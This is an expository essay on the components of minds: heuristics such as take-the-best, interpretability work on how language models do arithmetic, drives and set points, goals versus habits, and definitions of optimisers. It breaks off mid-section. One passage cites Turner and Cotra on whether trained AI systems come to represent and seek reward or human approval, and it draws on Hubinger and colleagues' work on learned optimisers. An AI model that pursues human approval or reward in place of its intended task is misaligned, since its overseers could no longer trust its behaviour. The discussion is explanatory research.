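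Pluralists think that several of these classifications can be correct. Biologists classify organisms by descent for some purposes and by ecological role for others, without supposing that either scheme must be false. Similarly, a neurologist predicting the effects of a stroke may need different categories from a psychologist studying how children learn to read. This is plausibly why Khalidi's kinds need not compete with Krickel and Goddu's. Pluralism cannot settle every dispute, because some classifications lead to incompatible predictions. For example, if a single system handled faces and other objects in the same way, there should be no patients like CK and WJ.

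## What is a heuristic, and how can one tell that a mind uses it?

A heuristic, such as running only if the bus is in sight, is a shortcut that a mind's components carry out, so nobody expects it to be a separate part of the brain. Psychologists usually have to infer it from people's choices, which is difficult because different procedures often lead to the same choice.

### Three uses of the word

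"Heuristic" comes from a Greek word for finding out. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, trace its modern use to the mathematician George Polya, who contrasted the heuristics that help people find a proof with the analysis that checks it. Herbert Simon, who had studied with Polya, proposed in the 1950s that people "satisfice", or look for an option that is good enough. Someone who needs a flat might decide that anything under £1,000 a month and within half an hour of work will do, and rent the first one that qualifies, without seeing every flat in the city or estimating the chance that a better one will come up tomorrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted a theory of rational behaviour that suited the information and computing power that organisms really have.

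From the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used heuristics to explain mistakes. One example is availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people they asked thought that letters such as K appear more often as the first letter of English words than as the third, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In fact, these letters appear more often in third position. Tversky and Kahneman compared people's answers with the laws of probability and statistics, and called systematic departures from those laws biases.

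The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses "heuristic" for a procedure with exact steps. A search rule determines what to look up and in what order, a stopping rule determines when to stop looking, and a decision rule turns the result into a choice. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe a heuristic for sorting heart attack patients by risk. It first checks the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours. If this is 91 or lower, the procedure classes the patient as high risk and stops, so being young cannot make up for low blood pressure. Otherwise, it checks whether the patient is over 62.5. Younger patients are classed as low risk, and older ones as high risk only if they have sinus tachycardia, a type of fast heartbeat.

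Gigerenzer (2008) denies that heuristics are always second-best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* therefore groups him with Simon as wanting to change the standard of good reasoning, whereas Tversky and Kahneman showed people failing to meet the existing one. The precision of the proposals matters more for working out what a mind contains. "Availability" does not specify how many examples people try to recall or when they stop trying. A procedure with rules for searching, stopping and deciding predicts a particular choice in each case, so experimenters can test it against a rival.

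### Take-the-best

The best-known procedure of this kind is take-the-best. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) illustrates it with the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If a person has heard of only one of the cities, she chooses that one. If she has heard of both, she goes through a list of cues, which are facts that tend to go with a large population, starting with the most valid cue, the one most often right when it favours one city over another. She stops at the first cue that one city has and the other, as far as she knows, lacks, and chooses the city that has it. If no cue separates the cities, she guesses.

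Here is a made-up example with two cities and four cues:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football team in the top division | 0.9 | yes | no |
| Fast rail service | 0.8 | no | yes |
| State capital | 0.7 | no | yes |
| University | 0.6 | no | yes |

Take-the-best stops at the football team and selects A. A weighted sum uses all four cues. If each cue is weighted by its validity, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1, so the weighted sum selects B. If A had the fast trains and B did not, the scores would be 1.7 and 1.3, and both methods would select A. They disagree only when the later cues favour the other city strongly enough to outweigh the first cue on which the cities differ.

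In a computer simulation by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, take-the-best was at least as accurate as every rival they tried, including multiple regression, a standard statistical method for weighting cues. This is less surprising if the cues overlap. For example, if most cities with a top football team also have fast trains, knowing about the trains adds little once you know about the team. The simulation shows that a mind could do well with take-the-best, but finding out whether people use it takes experiments.

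### Which procedure do people use?

A person's choices are the obvious evidence of which procedure she uses. Experimenters can ask her about many pairs on which the procedures disagree, such as A and B, and calculate which procedure makes her answers most probable, allowing for occasional slips. They have to do this for each person separately, because the average answers of people who use different procedures could fit a procedure that none of them uses.

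Experimenters can also record what people look up. *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (2009) describes information boards, which hide each fact behind a card that people open with a click. Someone who uses take-the-best should open the most valid cue for both options and stop if the options differ on it. Someone who computes a weighted sum should open every card.

Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks tested take-the-best in this way in 2003. People could pay for facts about two imaginary companies before choosing which one's shares to buy. Most people bought only some of the facts, but only a third followed all of take-the-best's rules for searching, stopping and deciding. Many others kept buying facts after finding one that distinguished the companies. The share who follow take-the-best may be even lower in everyday decisions, because the facts in this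 experiment cost money, and Arndt Bröder had reported in 2000 that such costs seem to make people switch to take-the-best.

Even if a person always chooses as take-the-best would, her choices cannot show whether she stopped at the first useful cue or added up all four. Suppose the four cues in the table have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A then scores 8 and B scores 7, so the weighted sum selects A, as take-the-best does. The two methods will agree about every pair of cities, because each weight is larger than all the smaller ones put together. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the ordering of cues in take-the-best lexicographic. It works like a dictionary, where the first letter that differs determines the order of two words. In general, a numerical version of such an ordering may need one cue to count infinitely more than the next, but for a short list of yes-or-no cues, finite weights are enough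 if they fall steeply.

Response times can help distinguish take-the-best from a weighted sum. Bröder and Gaissmaier, in *Sequential processing of cues in memory-based multiattribute decisions*, reasoned that people who check cues one at a time should take longer when the first cue that separates the options is further down the list. They found this pattern among people whose choices fitted take-the-best. But a weighted sum could produce a similar pattern. In the drift-diffusion model, where evidence builds up to a threshold, people respond more slowly when the evidence is nearly balanced. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, two cities that differ only on the first cue are 8 points apart, while two that differ only on the last are 1 point apart and should take longer to judge. Cities A and B would make a better test. Take-the-best predicts a fast answer because the first cue separates them, while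 the weighted sum predicts a slow one because their totals, 8 and 7, are close.

### Heuristics without beliefs or goals

Dogs catch Frisbees by running so that the angle at which they see the Frisbee stays constant. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that bats, birds and dragonflies do much the same when they chase prey. A dog can learn to do this by trial and error if the ways of running that end in a catch become more frequent. It doesn't need to believe that a constant angle leads to a catch, and a physicist who does believe this may still be bad at catching. Unlike a belief, which is true or false, a heuristic works well in some surroundings and badly in others.

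Take-the-best seems to need more knowledge than the dog's heuristic, because somebody has to rank the cues. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson pointed out in 2002 how much work this could take. Gigerenzer's group used 83 cities and nine cues, so checking every cue on all 3,403 pairs of cities takes 30,627 comparisons. People could avoid this by learning a rough order from experience or from one another, without any beliefs about validities. Take-the-best would then be simple to use partly because people had already done the harder task of learning the order.

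A heuristic can also serve a goal without representing it. The dog may well want the Frisbee, but the rule about the angle would work just as well in an animal that did not represent the catch. Psychologists can test whether an outcome guides an action by making the outcome worthless and seeing whether the action stops. Take-the-best searches only through cues, whereas an optimiser might search through possible outcomes for a good one.

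### Do language models add with a "bag of heuristics"?

Researchers can look for heuristics directly in a neural network. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In the later layers of their main model, Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (single units of the network) per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for most of its arithmetic.

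Nikankin and colleagues then checked which arithmetic problems activated each neuron. One responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the answer left a certain remainder on division. Of the most important neurons, 91% matched at least one such simple rule. Many of these neurons make answers that fit their rule slightly more likely, and the effects add up. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but several together can identify it, because 158 is the only number between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

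They call this a "bag of heuristics", and conclude that the models use neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers. Unlike take-the-best, the bag has no search order or stopping rule. All the neurons contribute at once, as in a weighted sum. So "heuristic" describes the individual neurons better than the whole process, because each neuron ignores most of the information.

To test the idea, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that matched a given rule. Accuracy on the sums covered by that rule fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. Sums that the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than sums it got right, but those neurons did less to promote the correct answer. This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but weaker evidence that they are an unorganised bag, since the researchers chose the types of rule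 themselves, as they acknowledge, and might have missed a pattern that connects them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed such a pattern after studying three models of similar size, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used. They found that the models represent a number by both its size and its position on dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. On the ten-step dial, adding 8 to 7 moves the pointer from 7 past 0 to 5, the last digit of 15. A neuron that responds to even answers might be responding to the position on the two-step dial, as part of a single method of addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out exactly how the models turn the dials, and their evidence was weaker for Llama than for the other two models.

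In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that the model uses both for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from a question about months into an addition problem, the model usually gave the sum (sometimes with an extra 100) and never a month. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons also fall into groups, one for each dial, and the neurons in a group jointly indicate the right position, so they are too well coordinated for "bag" to describe them well.

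Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a different kind of organisation, with largely separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. For example, the model correctly adds 347 and 231 to get 578. If the units neurons are given the activity they would have for 261 + 512 = 773, only the last digit should change, making the answer 573. In Llama 3 8B, this kind of change worked in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristic neurons are fragments of these groups, since a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 may just detect a 9 in the hundreds place. But the groups are large, averaging about 60% of the neurons in a layer. The main experiments also left out sums that involve carrying, and when the researchers tested these, other parts of the network seemed to handle the carrying.

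Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found some support for Nikankin and colleagues in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. Three Llama models used many of the same neurons for written sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one fixed over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But the copied activity may already have contained the answer, so the result doesn't explain why the model failed. In the largest model, only 31% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, so the neurons' importance is better established than the rules they are labelled with.

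Mistakes also cannot show whether a mind is using a heuristic or an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the models' imperfect accuracy with the reliability of a true algorithm, but an algorithm can go wrong if it runs on noisy signals. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues on long additions, in which answers tend to be off by one because noise distorts the signal for carrying.

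For addition, the evidence now favours a more organised method than a bag of separate rules. The evidence is weaker for other tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark's dials explained division and multiplication by 1.5 less well, and Baeumel and colleagues tested only addition and subtraction. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses heuristics to explain how models compare quantities, but allows that the same model may also compute exactly. Models may also differ from one another. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when networks learn addition from scratch and give each answer as a single unit of text, several strategies can work, and how the networks learn to represent numbers depends partly on the training algorithm and partly on chance.

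## What sets a mind's ends: drives, goals or objective functions?

A dog can catch a Frisbee by keeping an angle constant, but that rule doesn't explain why the dog wants the Frisbee. People use the word "goal" for at least five different things when they explain what an animal or a person wants. Suppose the woman who ran for her bus gets home thirsty and goes to the kitchen for a glass of water.

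- A *drive* is an internal state that pushes behaviour toward correcting a bodily need. Her thirst is inside her, and it makes water more attractive than it was an hour ago.
- A *reward signal* is brain activity that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. This is also inside her, but it works mainly through learning. If drinking from the tap produces the signal, she will go to the tap more readily next time.
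- A *goal* in the strict sense is a represented outcome that guides the choice of action. She has one if she goes to the kitchen because she expects to find water there and wants it. This is the closest of the five to what philosophers call a desire.
- A *utility function* is the economist's summary of her choices, which need not be inside her at all.
- An *objective function* is a score that a learning or selection process raises or lowers. For evolution, the score is roughly reproductive success. This helps explain why people get thirsty, but it belongs to the history of her species, and she need not represent it.

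### Drives and set points

Clark Hull's theory of drives dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Hull held that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces a drive. A rat that finds water on the left of a maze learns to turn left because drinking reduces its thirst. He also held that the tendency to act equals habit strength multiplied by drive strength, so a well-trained rat that isn't thirsty will not run for water.

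Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, list three facts that Hull could not explain. Animals eat and drink before they lack anything. People work for money, which doesn't itself reduce any bodily need. Food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, though it reduces hunger as much as food eaten normally. Keramati and Gutkin combine Hull's main idea with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions bring the most reward over time.

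In their theory, each quantity that the body regulates, such as water or temperature, has a current level *h* and an ideal level *h\**, called the set point. The drive is the distance between the body's present state H and the set points:

D(H) = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive grows. If eating or drinking something changes the levels by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

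r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose *n* is 4, *m* is 2, and the woman's body is 10 units short of water but otherwise at its set points. Her drive is the square root of 10⁴, which is 100. If each glass of water adds 4 units, the first leaves her 6 units short and lowers her drive to 36, so its reward is 64. The second glass is worth 32. The third takes her from 2 units below the set point to 2 units above it, so it is worth nothing, and a fourth would be worth −32. If she were also 10 units short of food, the first glass would be worth only about 35, which fits evidence that one strong need weakens other motives. The formula also makes her cautious, because one glass for certain is worth 64, while an even chance of two glasses or none is worth 48 on average.

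Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, as long as it gives less weight to later rewards than to earlier ones. If it weighted them equally, a dangerous delay would not reduce its total reward. For example, if the woman drinks until she reaches the set point, her total reward is 100. If she first waits until she is 20 units short, she loses 300 and then gains 400, which also comes to 100.

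The theory can explain anticipation because the animal learns what usually follows a cue. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. In the model, warming up early is rewarding because it prevents a larger deviation from normal temperature later. Money gets its value in a similar way, by predicting things that directly reduce a need.

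Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much something will reduce a need, which would explain why injected food isn't rewarding. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then made the green key useless and supplied water for pecks at a yellow key, by mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The animals that could drink soon switched to the yellow key and stopped pecking when they had had enough, but the animals with the tube never switched. Yet water reduced thirst by either route, since animals that received it both ways stopped after the same total amount. So a drive differs from a reward signal, because water in the stomach reduces thirst without rewarding the action that produced it.

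The theory is less convincing about overeating. People keep eating very tasty food after they stop being hungry, and Keramati and Gutkin explain this by adding extra reward for such food, which in effect admits that some rewards don't reduce a drive. A set point also need not be stored. A lake can stay at a steady level because it drains faster as it fills, though nothing in it represents that level. Keramati and Gutkin accept that opposing processes in the body could produce a set point in the same way, and their equations would still apply. An animal could therefore have a drive without representing the state that the drive pushes it towards.

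### Goal-directed action and habit

A rat might press a lever because it expects food, or only because past rewards have strengthened its tendency to press. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, devised a way to tell which. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and gave them another type whether or not they pressed. Then they made each rat averse to one of the foods by making the rat ill after eating that food. In the experimental group this was the food the rats had earned, and in the control group it was the free food. They then let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food.

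The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less than the control group. Illness alone cannot explain this, because both groups had been ill, and a further test showed their aversions were about equally strong. The rats also could not have learned during the final test that pressing now produced something disgusting, because it produced nothing. If training had only linked the sight of the lever to pressing, that link would have been the same in both groups. So the rats must have learned which food the lever produced, and used this together with the food's new value. That makes the food a goal in the strict sense, though the experiment doesn't show that rats have anything as elaborate as the concept FOOD.

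The method also works without illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), researchers let mice drink one of two flavours freely for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with limited training pressed the lever less if they had just drunk their fill of the flavour it used to produce.

With more training, a goal-directed action can become a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that keep pressing a lever for food they would refuse if offered it. The amount of training isn't all that matters. In experiments by Bouton and his colleagues, rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing. When they earned food during only about half of the tones, their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards, though about 360 rewards can produce a habit under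 other conditions. When they earned food during every tone, they formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is fully predictable. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the cue was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was predictable.

A rat can also know what outcome an action leads to before it has learned that it no longer wants that outcome. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. After one bout of illness, the rats did less of the action that came just before the sugar, but they did less of the earlier action only if they had tasted the sugar again since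 the illness. So the value that guides the earlier steps of a plan may depend on what the animal remembers of the taste.

The test is harder to interpret when behaviour does not change. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that researchers have had trouble reproducing the shift from action to habit in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the procedure does not make the outcome much less attractive, a goal-directed action will look like a habit. For example, a person who keeps eating crisps after a large lunch may still want them, rather than be eating out of habit.

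### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that reward has separable parts. "Liking" is the pleasure a reward gives, and "wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, has on behaviour. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and Berridge uses these reactions to measure liking. In 1989 he and his colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of the brain. The rats would not eat, and would have starved without tube-feeding, but they still reacted normally when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. In 2003 Susana Peciña, Berridge and others reported the opposite case in mice with unusually high dopamine levels, which ran to a sweet reward more eagerly than other mice but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

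A drive can quickly change what an animal wants. In an experiment that Mike Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, a lever appeared just before a rat got a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, though they had never tasted the salt in a state in which they would enjoy it. This seems to conflict with the finding that rats must taste a food again before its new value affects their actions. But approaching a cue is different from choosing an action for its outcome, and Balleine and colleagues think separate processes control the two.

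The weakest point in this evidence is the measure of pleasure. Rats with only a working brainstem also lick their lips at sugar, so the reaction might be a reflex that involves no pleasure. But according to Keramati and Gutkin, drugs that block the brain's opioids weaken these reactions in rats and also lower people's ratings of how pleasant food is, which suggests that the reactions and the ratings measure something similar. Wanting, in Berridge's sense, also differs from having a goal. A cue can make a smoker want a cigarette that she doesn't expect to enjoy and has decided not to smoke.

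### Does a mind contain the objective that shaped it?

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but hardly anyone eats in order to have more descendants. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that organisms carry out adaptations rather than pursue fitness itself. Ancestors who liked sweet things probably got more energy from fruit and left more children. Their descendants inherited the liking but no knowledge of why it had been useful. A person whose goal was reproductive success would lose interest in sweets if they began to damage her health, but people go on liking sweets even when this happens.

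Alex Turner, an AI researcher, made a parallel argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In a common family of training methods, called policy-gradient methods, a network's weights θ change after each action by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gives action *a* in situation *s*, and the term with ∇ is the change in weights that would most increase the logarithm of that probability. R is the reward, and α sets the size of the step. A large reward therefore makes the action much more likely next time. The reward determines how the weights change, but the network can learn to act well without representing the reward.

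Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, give an example of how little information about reward a learner may keep. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A similar learner may finish with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It will always choose the third action, which is one of the best, but its strengths don't show that the fourth is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. If the juice became disgusting, the learner would go on choosing the same action until further training changed its strengths, so it has a habit in the sense used in the rat experiments.

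Some replies to Turner point to systems that do represent reward, such as game-playing programs that plan by predicting the reward of possible moves. Ajeya Cotra argued, also in 2022, that a capable system might learn to represent reward even if nobody designed it to. If its many training tasks have only human approval in common, working out what people will approve of is a good strategy for all of them. Turner's argument allows for this, since he denies only that training on reward automatically produces a system that seeks reward.

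The parallel between training and evolution is also loose. Evolution changes genes, and each animal then learns a great deal in its lifetime, while training directly changes the weights that produce the network's behaviour. But neither process guarantees that the objective becomes part of the resulting animal or network. Finding out whether it has requires studying the animal or network itself.

### Does the brain compute value?

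Economists do not usually claim that people have utility functions in their heads. Milton Friedman compared people making choices to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had worked out the geometry. Many neuroscientists go further and think the brain gives each option a number on a single scale that covers food, money, safety and everything else, though Hayden and Niv think it usually does not.

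Hayden and Niv point out that even stable preferences may not fit any set of numbers, because someone can consistently choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Heuristics such as take-the-best also produce choices without an overall score for each option. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, respond more strongly to better options, but their responses often depend on what else is available. In a 1999 study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded more strongly to a reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. Hayden and Niv add that some of these neurons may be responding to a particular juice rather than to its value. They propose a stricter test, which no one had tried as far as they knew. If neurons encode value on a single scale, a new combination of two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should produce much the same activity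 as one offer of 0.10 ml.

Some evidence suggests that these neurons do more than identify the juice. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes neurons that responded less to an odour associated with a juice after the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. The juice was the same, but the animal presumably wanted it less. The weaker response could instead reflect a loss of attention.

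Hayden and Niv also cite an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. Later they had to choose between the worse option from the rewarding pair and the better option from the punishing pair. They tended to choose the latter, though it was worth less. Hayden and Niv conclude that people had learned which option to favour in each pair, rather than what each option was worth. Palminteri argued that people do learn values, but relative to the average for the pair. Either explanation counts against the idea that people value options on a single scale that stays the same in every situation.

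Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that a single scale may be used before the moment of choice. If rewards from food and safety both adjust the same tendencies to act, the learning process must be able to compare them. Value may also help people choose a heuristic. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths found evidence that people learn which strategies work best in which situations by weighing accuracy against time and effort. Sripada argues that inconsistent choices violate the axioms of utility theory but are compatible with a brain that calculates value differently in different contexts.

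These replies make it plausible that the brain uses a common scale somewhere, but they do not refute much of Hayden and Niv's case. Sripada agrees that people who use a heuristic do not choose directly by the value of the options, and Hayden and Niv accept that models of learning assume rewards that can be added together. The remaining dispute is mostly about how often people value the options when they choose. Sripada's weakest argument on this point is that a learned policy conveys information about value because it picks out the best action. A policy can do that without containing any values, just as a list of turns can describe the shortest route to the station without containing any distances.

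Experiments that interfere with the brain have not settled the question. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, disrupted monkeys' comparisons by electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found no effect on rats' choices from switching off the middle part of the same area. The two studies used different species and different parts of the area, so both results could be right. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that signals resembling value also occur in several other regions, so an animal might be able to compare options without relying on any particular region.

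### Goals as programs

Many human goals don't correspond to a set point, or even to one outcome. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. His success depended on where he had parked before, so nobody could judge it by looking at the car park on a given day. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, propose that people represent such goals as something like small computer programs, which take a record of what someone did and return a score. Wild's might keep a list of the spaces he has used and add a point for each new one.

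To study such goals, Davidson and colleagues put people in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a game for one player. They translated 98 of the games by hand into a programming language that can express conditions such as "until" and "then". For example, a simple throwing game awards a point if the player holds a ball, then lets go of it, and then the ball comes to rest in the bin. Of 126 different structures in the programs, the five most common accounted for almost half of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. We would expect this if people build new goals mostly from familiar parts, much as they build new thoughts from concepts. People also relied on what they knew about objects. Their games involved throwing balls and stacking blocks, but never stacking balls.

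Davidson and colleagues then wrote a program that invents games. It learned to score the human games above scrambled versions of them, then searched for new games that scored well. A hundred people rated a selection without knowing which games were human. When an invented game was of the same general type as a human one, their ratings did not differ significantly. More unusual inventions were rated about 1.4 points lower for human-likeness on a five-point scale. The raters often disagreed with one another, so the first comparison could have missed a real difference of about 0.7 points.

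The ratings also cannot show that a player's brain contains such a program or uses its score as a reward signal. Davidson and colleagues had told people to include a scoring system, so it's not surprising that programs that produce scores could describe the games. They also admit that it isn't obvious how to write a program for a goal as abstract as doing well in school. A pupil can have that goal for years without deciding how much a good mark in history would make up for a bad one in physics.

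## When does part of a mind count as an optimiser?

A woman who wants to get home might compare the bus, the tram and a taxi and take whichever she expects to be quickest, or she might walk to the bus stop because she always does. Some researchers use "optimiser" only for a system that compares options, as she does in the first case, while others use it for anything that reliably brings about a certain result. The two definitions classify even simple devices differently, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

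### Results or process?

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimisation by its results. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts, but only weakly, because it withstands only a few kinds of disturbance. Moving billiard balls don't count, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest.

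One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting a guess *x*. With a step size of 0.05, the rule is

new x = x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2).

Starting from 1, the program produces the guesses 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. If someone changes the guess to 2 partway through, the next guess is 1.2 and the program carries on as before. Most programs would fail or give a wrong answer after such a change. Some starting guesses don't work, although Flint says that any will do. From −1 the program approaches minus the square root of 2, and from 4 it gets further away at every step.

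*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimiser by this definition. Flint also excludes the bottle cap, but because it does nothing to bring back water that has escaped.

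Four other cases show where the definitions differ:

- *A thermostat.* Together with a heater, it brings a room from many starting temperatures to about 20°C, and does so again after someone opens a window. It therefore counts by results. It represents the target temperature but considers no alternatives, so it fails the process test.
- *A bacterium.* *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so bacteria gather near food from many starting points. This also counts by results. The bacterium compares the present concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago, but it never compares two possible directions.
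- *A chess program.* It beats weaker opponents from many positions, and plays on towards a win if someone moves one of its pieces. It also considers possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. It counts on both definitions.
- *A lookup table.* Suppose someone records the chess program's move in every possible position, and builds a machine that only looks up the answer. The machine wins the same games, so it counts by results. But it compares nothing, and Hubinger and colleagues say that a system which learns the right output for each input separately is never an optimiser.

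Nobody could tell the chess program from the table by its moves alone, so behaviour can never prove that a system is an optimiser under the process definition. Behaviour can still be good evidence, because a table of every chess position would be too large to build. A system that plays well in positions it has never seen must be working out its moves, though it could be using good heuristics instead of search.

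Flint's definition has a different limitation, because it applies to whole systems and not to their parts. A person trying to get rich and the economy around them may together be an optimising system, and that system would stop working without the person's liver. Flint thinks asking whether the liver is the optimiser makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". Sometimes a part does stand out, such as the memory of a robot that is moving a vase. A tiny change to that memory can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, whereas no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different valley floor. Flint calls this property of the robot retargetability. It is a useful sign that a part stores something like a goal, but a thermostat has it too, since turning the dial changes its target temperature.

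Some cases fit neither definition well. A program can find the lowest value of x² − 6x by setting the slope, 2x − 6, to zero, which gives x = 3. It solves the optimisation problem exactly without trying alternatives or keeping a running guess that someone could disturb. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimiser".

### Selection and control

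Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, thinks the word "optimiser" covers two different things. A selection process can try many options, find out how good each one is, and output the best. Only the final output matters. A control process gets one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best, and each turn it makes affects which turns it can make next. The Frisbee-catching dog, thermostats and bacteria are also controllers in this sense.

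Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection, and Demski points out that this leaves out some powerful systems. A missile might have a simple model of where its target is going and calculate its course from a formula, without searching. It would represent its objective and reason about how to achieve it, but would not count as an optimiser.

The two kinds of process often occur together. A chess program is a controller during a game, because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among simulated ones. Its search can only find moves that are good according to its model of the game, while its success as a controller depends on what the opponent does. A person who plans a journey with an old timetable may select the best route according to the timetable and still get home late. Selection can also produce a controller, as when evolution produced the bacterium's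 way of swimming.

Demski doesn't claim to have found a sharp boundary between selection and control. Evolution complicates one proposal, that selection is about the final output while control is about every outcome along the way. Evolution is a clear case of selection, but the organisms it tries out live and die along the way. Demski suggests that selection and control may be ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. This seems right for the chess program but less convincing for the thermostat, which has no list of options to analyse.

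Satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough, is selection with a lower standard. If one flat in five is good enough, someone looking for a flat needs to see five on average, whether the city has 200 flats to let or 20,000. Simon thought that people also raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when good options are scarce.

A satisficer searches through options and tests them against a criterion that she represents, so she is close to what Hubinger and colleagues describe. Whether "good enough" counts as scoring high is mostly a question of wording. She doesn't need to know how good the remaining flats are likely to be, as she would if she were calculating when to stop, so it is hard to argue that she is really maximising, even if we count the time and effort of seeing more flats.

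### Do people plan? The two-step task

A devaluation test shows whether an animal's action depends on its outcome, but usually only once per animal. The task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) gives evidence on every trial. People first chose between two symbols, which we can call left and right. Left led to one pair of options (red) 70% of the time and another (blue) 30% of the time, and right did the reverse. They then picked one option from that pair and either won money or didn't. The chances of winning changed slowly, so people had to keep learning.

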